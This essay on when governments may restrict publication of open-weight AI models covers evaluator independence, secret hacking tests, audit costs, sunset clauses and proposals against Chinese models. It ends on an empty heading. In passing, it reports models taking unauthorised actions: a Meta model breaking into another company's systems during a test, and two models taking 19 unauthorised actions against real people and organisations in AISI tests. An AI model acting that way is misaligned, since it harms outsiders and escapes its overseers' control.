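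An outright limit is justified when the possible damage is severe, no equally capable model is already public, and researchers have tested milder measures and found that they fall short. All three conditions are needed. A model that helps people write spam doesn't justify a ban even if no safeguard works on it, and a ban on a model that only matches Kimi K3 at hacking would come too late. Because tests are required, a hosted provider can't just assert that safeguards are hopeless. But an open-weight developer could abuse the requirement by always suggesting one more safeguard to try, so a government needs to be able to hold back a release while the tests run.

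At the end of 2026, hacking comes closest to meeting the conditions. The strongest hosted models can turn known browser flaws into attacks that give full control, which Kimi K3 failed to do in tests. An open-weight model that could do this would be a large step beyond any that has been publicly tested. Filtering is poorly suited to hacking, tamper-resistant training only delays a determined group, and patching is uneven. But defenders could also run such a model privately, and nobody has measured how much that would help them.

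If open-weight models lag hosted ones by six to seven months, one would be expected to match the April 2026 hosted models at hacking in October or November. Such a model may already be out or may arrive soon, and its developer will probably be Chinese, so an American ban on publication would not apply. If the developer were DeepSeek, its own policy would apply. But hosted models have improved since April, so a model at the April level would probably fall short of the leading ones. DeepSeek would then have to put it through the middle set of checks, which includes tests and committee approval, but would not have to show a safety margin below the red lines.

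## Who should judge the evidence?

DeepSeek's own ethics committee would decide whether the evidence about such a model was good enough. Hosted providers would be no better as judges, since they would gain from a refusal. Most proposals therefore call for independent review, meaning review by people who have access to the evidence and do not gain from the result. Nearly every reviewer claims to be independent, so it helps to break the claim into parts outsiders can check.

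### The parts of independence

When choosing reviewers, it matters who pays them, who appoints and can dismiss them, how much of the model they see, who decides whether they publish, who can appeal, and whether they work for or invest in a rival. The table compares four existing arrangements.

| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) | Private evaluators | Advisory panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
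| Who pays | American taxpayers | British taxpayers | Often the developer | Usually the government |
| Who appoints | The administration | The British government | The developer picks the firm | Usually the government |
| What they see | Models that labs lend, and any published weights | The same | Whatever the contract allows | Mostly documents |
| Who decides on publication | The administration | The institute, as part of a government department | Often the developer must agree | Usually the panel |
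| Who can appeal | Nobody needs to, as findings bind no one | The same | The developer can hire another firm | Nobody needs to, as advice binds no one |
| Ties to rivals | Some staff came from labs | The same | May work for several labs | Members may have industry funding |

Good evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some readings. Those auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories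 then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered by itself.

Private AI evaluators work under something like the old Gujarat system. They also make mistakes and have reason to play them down. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that a third-party company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access. Irregular stressed that the model had not escaped from its test environment. That may well be right, but Irregular had a stake in how people saw the incident.

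Advisory panels can have stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI providers and must declare their interests publicly. The panel can alert regulators to a dangerous model, but it does not decide what action to take.

### The American and British institutes

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a lot of AI safety research.) CAISI has about $15 million this year, a third of it from a government loan. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several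 weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

CAISI's leaders have also been easy to remove. In April 2026 the White House dismissed Collin Burns four days after he took charge. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) explains that Anthropic was at odds with the Trump administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

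A government has good reason to worry about a judge who recently worked for one of the companies being judged. But Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety, so the White House wasn't applying a general rule. Nor could it easily ban everyone who has worked in the industry, because fewer than 1 per cent of people with AI doctorates go into government. A workable rule would require former staff of every lab to sell their shares and stay off cases about their old employer for a couple of years.

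Current ties matter more. Axios reports that Amazon flagged the kind of weakness that led to the June export controls on Anthropic. Amazon invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to hurt it. Whatever Amazon wanted, officials could have tested the weakness themselves, but they had no agreed standard for how serious such a weakness had to be to justify export controls.

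AISI is more independent of the companies than of its own government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. It depends on the companies' goodwill for early access to hosted models, which could discourage harsh findings. Even so, it has published an embarrassing finding about its own tests in July, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations after AISI staff had given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards.

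### Do CAISI's evaluations serve trade policy?

The main complaint about CAISI's reports on Chinese models is that they serve American trade policy. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business and also runs export controls. Its mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. (The centre has a new name, presumably because of an order telling officials to say "Super Intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes.)

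In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek trailed American models. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised the "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", while Tom's Hardware cautioned that other benchmarks might give different results. CAISI's supporters in Congress also value it partly as a competitive tool. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research, and praised earlier reports for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

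CAISI's defenders can reply that its findings don't always favor American industry, since it rated the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as capable overall as an American model only six months older. They can also point out that CAISI ran its July 2026 tests of Kimi K3 jointly with AISI and stated their limits, including that Kimi's hosting setup had allowed only a selection of the hacking tests. Anyone who doubts the results on public benchmarks can download the weights and rerun the benchmarks. Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests, such as PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. Keeping a test private stops developers from training on the questions, but it means outsiders have to trust the score.

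The timing of publication is harder to defend. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. An office trying to produce propaganda would presumably have published them quickly. But the episode shows that politicians control when the public learns the results, and perhaps which results. If CAISI tested ten Chinese models, found five dangerous and published only those five reports, readers would get a false picture of Chinese models even though every report was accurate.

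In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report after that, so the halt was either partial or short. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that the newer reports no longer covered Chinese censorship, although the administration's plan had asked for that coverage. The GLM-5.2 report does lack such a section. A business choosing a model might want one, but repeating Beijing's views does not make a model more useful to a hacker. Evidence for a safety restriction should come from the reports' sections on dangerous abilities, not from findings on censorship, price or market share.

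### The secret testing framework

The June 2026 executive order on AI security told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments. In August the White House finished a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House has kept it private, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

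Nolan's sources say that the framework covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a national security risk, but that neither term is clearly defined. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported the exemption for open models. Developers of open-weight models avoid the burden of vetting, but some fear that customers will prefer hosted models that seem to have the government's approval. A company that doesn't know whether its model is eligible can't address that concern by requesting a test.

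Secrecy also prevents most of the checks that could reveal entrenchment. Outsiders need a hacking test's threshold to be public before they can see whether it sits where danger begins or where competition with hosted models begins. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute made a similar point about safety, arguing that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the tests that companies pass. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, warns that people may suspect favouritism whether officials approve a model or block it. Londoño works for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, but his complaint matches that of groups that want more regulation.

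Some of the secrecy is justified. Detailed tests of attack skills could help criminals evaluate and improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A test might use unfixed software flaws, and a full record of a successful attack would show others how to repeat it. In biology, proof that a model gives correct advice about making a virus would have to include that advice.

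Biological tests need to stay secret longer than hacking tests. Once companies have fixed a flaw, publishing the test does much less harm, and several hacking tests already use only known flaws. Biological instructions stay dangerous because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software.

### Cleared reviewers and public reasons

As a compromise, officials could let outside experts see the secret evidence and give everyone else the reasons for the decision. Londoño argues that the government could publish its definitions and criteria while withholding the dangerous details. Officials could also publish the type of test, the number of attempts, the threshold, the model's result, the reviewers' names and interests, and any dissent. For example, a summary might state that a model completed a simulated attack in 34 of 100 attempts, that the limit was 20, and that one of five reviewers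 thought the simulation too easy. A criminal would learn very little from this summary, but a developer would have enough detail to dispute it.

The reviewers would need security clearance and could not work for or own shares in an AI company. Universities, non-profits and allied institutes such as AISI could supply them. The government could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test in advance to show that nobody had later changed it to suit a particular model. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the test file, and any edit to the file would produce a different string.

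British courts already use something similar. In some national security cases, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate examines secret evidence on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it. The lawyer generally can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards, so mistakes that only that person would notice can go uncorrected. A developer would face the same problem if, for example, the testers had run its model with the wrong settings. Showing the developer its own model's answers would fix much of this and rarely reveal anything it couldn't find out itself.

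An agency that grants clearances could withdraw them from reviewers who criticise it, so somebody else should hear disputes over clearances. A right to appeal the decision itself is another safeguard. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), senators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Such a challenge would mean little unless judges could see the secret evidence. If only developers could appeal, the courts could correct wrong refusals but not wrong approvals.

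### Audits that small developers can't afford

Requiring every developer to pay for an independent audit can shut out most developers of open-weight models, even though the rule applies to everyone equally. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with more than a million dollars' worth of computing time. A university group that spent two million dollars on a model could hardly afford another million to test how it could be misused.

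The audit's checklist can exclude developers too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball, lists safeguards that good oversight might encourage, including monitoring how people use a model. Ball concedes that developers of open-weight models often can't do this. If auditors required monitoring, many open-weight models would fail, however harmless they were. Auditors should instead ask how much damage a model could do without monitoring. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for common protocols for independent assessment. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, notes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Common protocols could help small developers by making audits cheaper, or they could favor OpenAI by requiring what it already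 does.

Public funding would solve the cost problem. At a million dollars a test, CAISI's whole $15 million budget would cover 15 models a year, and the $84 million that the Institute for Progress recommends would cover 84. A levy on AI companies could raise the money. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would pay $65 million on its $65 billion in annual revenue, more than four times CAISI's present budget. But Congress should fix the rate and pass the money on automatically, so that the testers don't come to depend on the companies that pay most.

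Free testing creates a queue, and the delay can protect hosted providers as effectively as a fee. A fixed deadline would limit that delay. CAISI's quick work on DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 suggests that 30 days is enough for hacking tests. A laboratory trial like Hong's would take too long, since that one ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. Biological reviews would therefore have to rely on quicker tests or on trials of earlier models.

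Legislators also have to decide what happens if the testers miss the deadline. Automatic approval would allow a dangerous model to be released because an office was short of staff, and automatic refusal would let officials ban models by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to allow one short extension, with published reasons, for models whose early results come close to the limit, and to let the rest be released.

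Developers of open-weight models lose little by handing over their weights a month before publishing them, whereas a company that sells hosted access risks theft by doing so. A Chinese developer might still refuse to give its weights to the NSA, but would perhaps be more willing to give them to a joint body run by several governments.

### Who brings evidence to regulators

The August framework reached only invited companies. Ordinary American rule-making is much more open. Agencies usually publish a proposal, invite comments from anyone and must consider them. Tran and colleagues, who found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, took their sample from this process. They searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept only consultations that were strongly about AI and had led to a government response. These had received 13,698 comments, from which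 they removed attachments shorter than two pages, supplementary files and mass-produced duplicates.

They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked its output against more than 100 comments labelled by hand. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites. In a comment of typical length, businesses cited about four sources, civil society groups about nine, and universities nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

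Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. More than half of the 779 commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55 per cent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints (papers released before peer review), compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. So an official reading comments on open weights should check who produced the evidence, whatever type of organisation submitted it.

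The study measures what commenters supplied and can't show whether their comments changed any rule. Tran and colleagues cite another study, of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Their two-page cut-off also removed more than 10,000 short comments, about four-fifths of them from individuals. The results would therefore leave out a one-page comment about the cost of an audit from a hobbyist who maintains a small open-weight model.

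### Competing private overseers

Governments short of expertise could license private companies or non-profits to judge the evidence. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, called this idea "regulatory markets". The government sets the goals, developers choose which licensed overseer to work with, and overseers compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the goals.

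Ball proposes a voluntary version. A developer that opts in must convince its overseer that it takes more care than the law normally requires. In return, it gets protection from lawsuits over harm done by people who misuse its models. Government could license any number of overseers, and they would compete on price, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball would have them oversee whole companies, because thresholds for individual models come to cover smaller firms over time.

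Protection from lawsuits would matter most to developers of open-weight models, because liability for downstream use can amount to a ban on publishing. The scheme removes that threat if an overseer can certify a careful open-weight developer, but if every overseer insists on monitoring, hosted providers get the protection and their open-weight rivals can still be sued.

Developers can capture private overseers too. An overseer that gives too many clients failing results will lose them to a more lenient one. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to please the factories they audited. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities while the banks that issued them paid the agencies' fees. With only a few large AI companies as clients, an overseer might depend on one of them for half its income. It could then be lenient towards that client's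 hosted models and strict about open-weight rivals, which would bring it very little money.

Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. A government could also assign overseers at random, pay them from a common pool and recheck some of their work, as the Gujarat experiment did. Random assignment would remove most of the competition for clients that is supposed to make regulatory markets efficient, though overseers could still compete for licences. Rechecking needs public testers at least as skilled as the overseers, so a government that can't afford a capable CAISI couldn't safely hand CAISI's work to a market.

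## When should a restriction expire?

Even a good reviewer's findings about AI go out of date quickly. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 overtook it by the end of July. A restriction based on June's evidence might have had little purpose by August, yet laws usually stay in force until somebody repeals them. A sunset clause instead ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

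### Renewal instead of repeal

Opponents of a permanent American law need a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature to repeal it, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters need the same approval to keep it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that permanent and temporary laws differ only in this default, which matters a great deal because passing any law is so hard. Elbridge Gerry argued in the First Congress that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block repeal.

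Whether a rule continues or lapses by default matters most when its costs are thinly spread, as in the earlier example of an AI company that gained $50 million a year at a cost of $5 to each customer. A permanent rule would probably survive, but a temporary one would lapse unless somebody argued for it. A temporary rule is also worth less to the company. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, permanent protection is worth about $500 million today, and one year's protection about $50 million. However, the company can lobby again at each renewal, and Gersen notes that legislators can use deadlines to extract favours from the industries affected.

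### Surveillance powers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened the government's surveillance powers and put expiry dates on the most controversial ones. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) traces three of them. Section 215 let agencies demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. Roving wiretaps followed a target from phone to phone, and the "lone wolf" power covered foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group or government. Congress first set all three to end on 31 December 2005. It extended them nine times, including five extensions of about three months or less, before they lapsed on 15 March 2020.

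The deadlines did not guarantee scrutiny. Congress kept renewing the lone wolf power even after the Justice Department acknowledged in 2009 that it had never used it. An early renewal added some safeguards to Section 215, but the largest change came in 2015, two years after the press revealed that the NSA was using the section to collect phone records in bulk. The controversy delayed renewal, and the powers lapsed on 1 June. Congress restored them a day later with new limits. The expiry date gave critics leverage, but they could use it only because they had learned from a leak what the agency was doing. An expiring restriction on AI models would have the same weakness if the test results were secret.

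Section 702, a separate power, lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a court order for each target. Each renewal since 2008 has set a new expiry date. Congress has generally used renewals to amend the section, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal tightened oversight of FBI searches but also required more kinds of companies to help with surveillance. Renewals can therefore broaden a rule, and a company that profits from limits on open-weight models could use each deadline to ask for more.

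In April 2026, five-year and 18-month extensions of Section 702 failed, and Congress passed two stopgaps. The House approved the second, for 45 days, by 261 votes to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they run out. Collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Two senior Republican senators asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

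### The assault weapons ban

Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons expire after ten years. From 13 September 1994, the law barred the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns, and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but exempted those already made. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, estimate that Americans owned at least 1.5 million of the banned guns and nearly 25 million guns with large magazines when the law took effect. By 2000, importers had brought in 4.7 million more large magazines made before the ban.

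Koper and colleagues found that assault weapons' share of gun crime fell by 17 to 72 per cent in the six cities they studied. But criminals' use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s, offsetting the fall. In June 2004, three months before the ban was due to expire, the researchers still thought it too early to judge its effect on gun crime, because the exempted stock would take years to run down. They expected renewing the ban to have a small effect at best, perhaps too small to measure reliably.

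The Senate had voted 52 to 47 in March to extend the ban for ten more years, as an amendment to a bill shielding gun makers from lawsuits. It then rejected the whole bill by 90 votes to 8, according to the Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for gun control. The House never voted on renewal. Republicans there cited studies that cast doubt on whether the ban worked, Kuhn reported in *No Gunfight On Capitol Corral*, while supporters cited a fall of almost two-thirds in the banned models' share of traced crime guns. The ban lapsed without either house voting against it on its merits, so its expiry isn't evidence that it had failed.

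A limit on publishing weights would have a similar problem with existing copies, and its effects might also be too small to measure by the deadline. Companies can also prepare for an expiry date. Five days before the gun ban ended, Senator Dianne Feinstein described an advertisement from the rifle maker ArmaLite that offered buyers a coupon for a free flash suppressor, which they could not legally fit to a new rifle until the ban lapsed (Congressional Record, 2004). An AI developer could similarly finish a model and wait to publish its weights on the first day the law allowed.

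### What studies of temporary laws find

Researchers disagree about whether expiry dates improve laws. Gersen thinks they suit newly recognised risks because they give legislators a set time to act on what they have learned. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, finds that expiry dates don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. The surveillance record partly supports both views, because Congress learned something in 2015 and very little in most other years.

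Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, studied American states that make agencies or rules expire. They associate expiry dates for whole agencies with the most consistent economic gains, although the gains vary a good deal between states. Expiry dates for individual rules help only when legislators actually review the rules and the rules lapse unless someone acts. Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes such reforms. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a Mercatus Center study, suggests that legislators like these reviews because the threat of expiry gives them bargaining power over agencies run by the governor's side.

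Expiry dates might also help a bad rule pass by reassuring people who would otherwise oppose it. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults, who read about proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance. Some versions had no expiry date, some had a fixed one, and some would expire depending on an evaluation. Expiry dates didn't raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but didn't have the same effect on conservatives considering liberal laws. The participants weren't legislators, and the subject wasn't AI. Still, opponents of a limit on open-weight models shouldn't accept it merely because it is temporary, since Congress has often renewed temporary surveillance powers.

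### Encryption in the 1990s

The closest precedent for limiting software that people run themselves is the American export control on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition because officials feared that hostile governments, terrorists and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. Inside the United States, people could use keys of any length.

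Faster computers soon made the limit hard to justify. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, found the 40-bit key to a Netscape browser session in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. That machine tried roughly 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

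American software companies bore much of the cost of US export controls on encryption, since they had to maintain a weak version for export or sell the weak one to everybody. Their foreign customers got poor protection for bank details and private messages. People who wanted strong encryption could find it anyway. Copies of PGP, a free program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. Because the controls hurt established American sellers, protecting those companies cannot have been the purpose. But a restriction sincerely meant to protect security can still remain in force after it stops being useful.

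At Congress's request, the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, examined the policy in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, but the committee concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without classified information. It recommended gradually loosening the controls, starting with 56-bit keys, but not abolishing them. It estimated that the controls affected at least a few hundred million dollars of sales a year.

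The government took more than three years to go further. From January 1997 it allowed exports of 56-bit products for two years, but only by companies that promised to develop key recovery, a system that would let the authorities obtain keys. Licences lasted six months, and renewal depended on the company's progress on key recovery. The expiry date applied to the concession, so exporters had to keep qualifying for renewal. Officials dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 they allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

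The Export Administration Act, the main US export law, expired in August 1994, but President Clinton kept its controls in force under emergency powers, which he renewed each year. Commercial encryption came under those controls in December 1996. A sunset clause on AI limits would therefore need to stop the president from reimposing them under other powers.

Ending the controls didn't undo all their effects either. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers and websites to fall back on the weak keys that companies had built in to satisfy the old export rules.

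Encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI because strong encryption mainly protects its user, while a model that is good at hacking can be used to attack other people. Outsiders also can't tell how much intelligence the agencies lost after 2000, so the outcome doesn't prove that the original fear was wrong. It does show that a technical limit can stay in force after it becomes obsolete if officials have no duty to revisit it. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the controls, but a developer shouldn't need years in court to get an obsolete limit reconsidered.

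### How long a delay is worth

A government can still allow a delayed release later, but nobody can recall a published model. Users permanently lose the benefits they would have had during the delay, though, so a delay is worthwhile only if the chance that the review finds a serious danger, multiplied by the damage avoided, exceeds those lost benefits. The earlier example of six months of testing assumed that the tests were certain to reveal any danger. Real reviewers can miss one, and each extra month of review usually adds less than the month before.

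Suppose, using invented figures, that a new open-weight model would be worth $50 million a month to its users, and there is a 4 per cent chance that it would enable $10 billion of damage. If it is dangerous, reviewers have a 50 per cent chance of discovering this each month until they do. They block the model if they find a danger.

| Length of review | Chance that it finds a danger | Expected damage avoided | Benefits lost | Net gain |
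|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | $200 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| 2 months | 3% | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| 3 months | 3.5% | $350 million | $150 million | $200 million |
| 6 months | 3.9% | $394 million | $300 million | $94 million |
| 12 months | 4% | $400 million | $600 million | −$200 million |

The third month's benefits only equal its drawbacks, and in every later month the drawbacks are greater. A longer review would make sense if the possible damage were greater or if the tests were slow to produce results, as laboratory trials in biology are.

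The gain from a delay shrinks if an equally capable model appears in the meantime, because criminals can use that one instead. If the chance of this during a three-month review is 50 per cent, the expected damage avoided falls from $350 million to $175 million, and the net gain falls from $200 million to $25 million. If the chance is above about 57 per cent, the delay costs more than it saves. Lawful users could also switch to the rival model, so they would lose somewhat less than the table assumes, but the developer under review would lose customers to a competitor that had not been reviewed.

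### Writing the clause

American AI proposals often set three-year time limits. The Cato Institute describes a 2026 bill whose provisions on CAISI would all expire after three years. A June 2026 House proposal would bar states from regulating AI model development for the same period (Whitford, 2026, *US House framework would preempt state AI development laws for three years*). An expiry date on CAISI's role seems misplaced, since legislators will need its evidence to decide whether to renew anything else.

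Three years is too long for a ban on publishing models above some level of hacking ability. If the level is what the best hosted models have just reached, open-weight models from abroad will probably reach it in six or seven months. But Congress needed two stopgaps for Section 702, so it can't rewrite an AI law twice a year. It could pass a law lasting several years under which each ban expires after six months unless an agency renews it and publishes its reasons. The agency would then have to review the evidence regularly, without Congress voting each time.

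Renewing a restriction should require a report, not just a statement that the danger continues. The report should name the models held back and the abilities that tests found, compare them with the best public model, estimate what lawful users have lost, and say whether a milder measure, such as DNA screening, is now ready. Its reviewers should neither enforce the restriction nor profit from it. They should publish well before the deadline, because Koper's evaluation left Congress three months to act in an election year.

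A ban can also end when a specified event occurs. If independent tests confirm that a public model matches the restricted ones in the dangerous skill, the ban on models at that level should end early. A threshold that rises automatically with the best public model has much the same effect. But the event-based approach requires reviewers to confirm that the public model is equal, and they could stall. A 30-day deadline would limit the delay. A developer could deliberately end the ban by publishing an equal model from a country the ban doesn't cover, but by then the ban would be protecting almost nobody. Limits on more capable models should stay in place.

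A restriction also needs a provision for accidental expiry. The one-day lapse in surveillance powers in 2015 did little lasting damage, because the agencies could start again. If a ban on publishing model weights lapsed for a day, a developer with a finished model could publish it, and restoring the ban would not undo the release. One automatic 60-day extension, usable only when the report or the vote is late, would prevent this without letting officials prolong the ban indefinitely.

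Companies may object that short-lived rules discourage them from investing in compliance. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $6 million to build and saves a developer $2 million a year in fees to outside testers. The developer would need three years to recover the cost, so it would not build the laboratory for a rule that might expire in six months. This objection supports making testing duties, and legal duties to screen DNA orders, last for many years. It gives little support to long bans, since holding back a model requires no special equipment.

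Short bans still create uncertainty for a developer deciding now whether to train a model it hopes to publish next year. If it can't predict whether a ban will be renewed, it may sell hosted access instead. Frequent renewal decisions could favour hosted providers even if officials end every ban on time, unless the government says in advance which test results would lead it to renew or drop each one.

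## How do real proposals fare under these tests?

In early December 2026, no American law stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights. Most of the proposals are drafts, and their sponsors have been rewriting them every few weeks. A good restriction would name a threat, include evidence that the model adds to it, and set a threshold that matches it. It would apply equally to hosted models, restrain the people who cause the harm, and work better than milder measures. Independent reviewers would check it, and it would expire. No current proposal meets all of these tests, and the informal measures, which have no published text, do worst.

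### Measures against Chinese models

American officials have weighed several measures against Chinese open-weight models since 2025. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes an executive order that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would have cut off unlicensed American access to them. The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory discouraging use of the models.

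The Commerce Department had also drafted supply-chain rules by the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3's release and staff changes at the White House then gave supporters of tighter limits more influence, but according to Mozilla, Washington still declined to impose a ban that summer.

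These measures conflate flaws that hurt American businesses using Chinese models with criminals' use of those models to attack people. The hosting order would address the flaws, which testers have found some evidence of, but it would do little about the criminals. Its threshold is the developer's nationality, which doesn't indicate how good a model is at hacking.

The guarantee is the worst part of the order, because nobody can guarantee that a model with trillions of weights has no hidden flaw. Suppose an American host earns $2 million a year from serving a Chinese model and faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a breach that costs $500 million. Its expected liability is $5 million a year, so it would drop the model, even if an American model carried the same risk. If the host were liable only when it had skipped a set of security tests costing $200,000, it would run the tests and keep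 $1.8 million. This rule would protect customers better, because somebody would have looked for the flaw.

Officials may not need a formal rule to discourage the use of Chinese models. A source close to the government told Axios that the current approach is "slower and more durable" than a ban, and pointed to procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on companies that use the models. Dean Ball, who proposed the scheme of private overseers and is now a strategist at OpenAI, predicted a similar approach: "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." He added that too much regulatory risk would scare off the large cloud providers and push start-ups to less reputable hosts.

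Pressure of this kind fails nearly every test. A bank's lawyers can't compare a hint with a threshold, appeal it or wait for it to expire. The pressure also has the most effect on banks and hospitals, which are the least likely to attack anybody. An advisory naming a specific flaw and the affected model version would be much easier to defend, because users could check the flaw and developers could fix it.

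The Decoder argues that limits would protect the market position of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that falling sales at those companies could hurt a stock market that depends heavily on AI. The first claim is plausible, although OpenAI and Google signed the July open letter and Anthropic's chief executive opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. The Decoder accepts that open models pose real security risks, but argues that a ban would do little to reduce them.

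The question is still open. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that officials were negotiating limits on Chinese models separately from their testing framework. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies buy a lot of AI, so the group also has an interest in cheap models.

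### Limits on distillation

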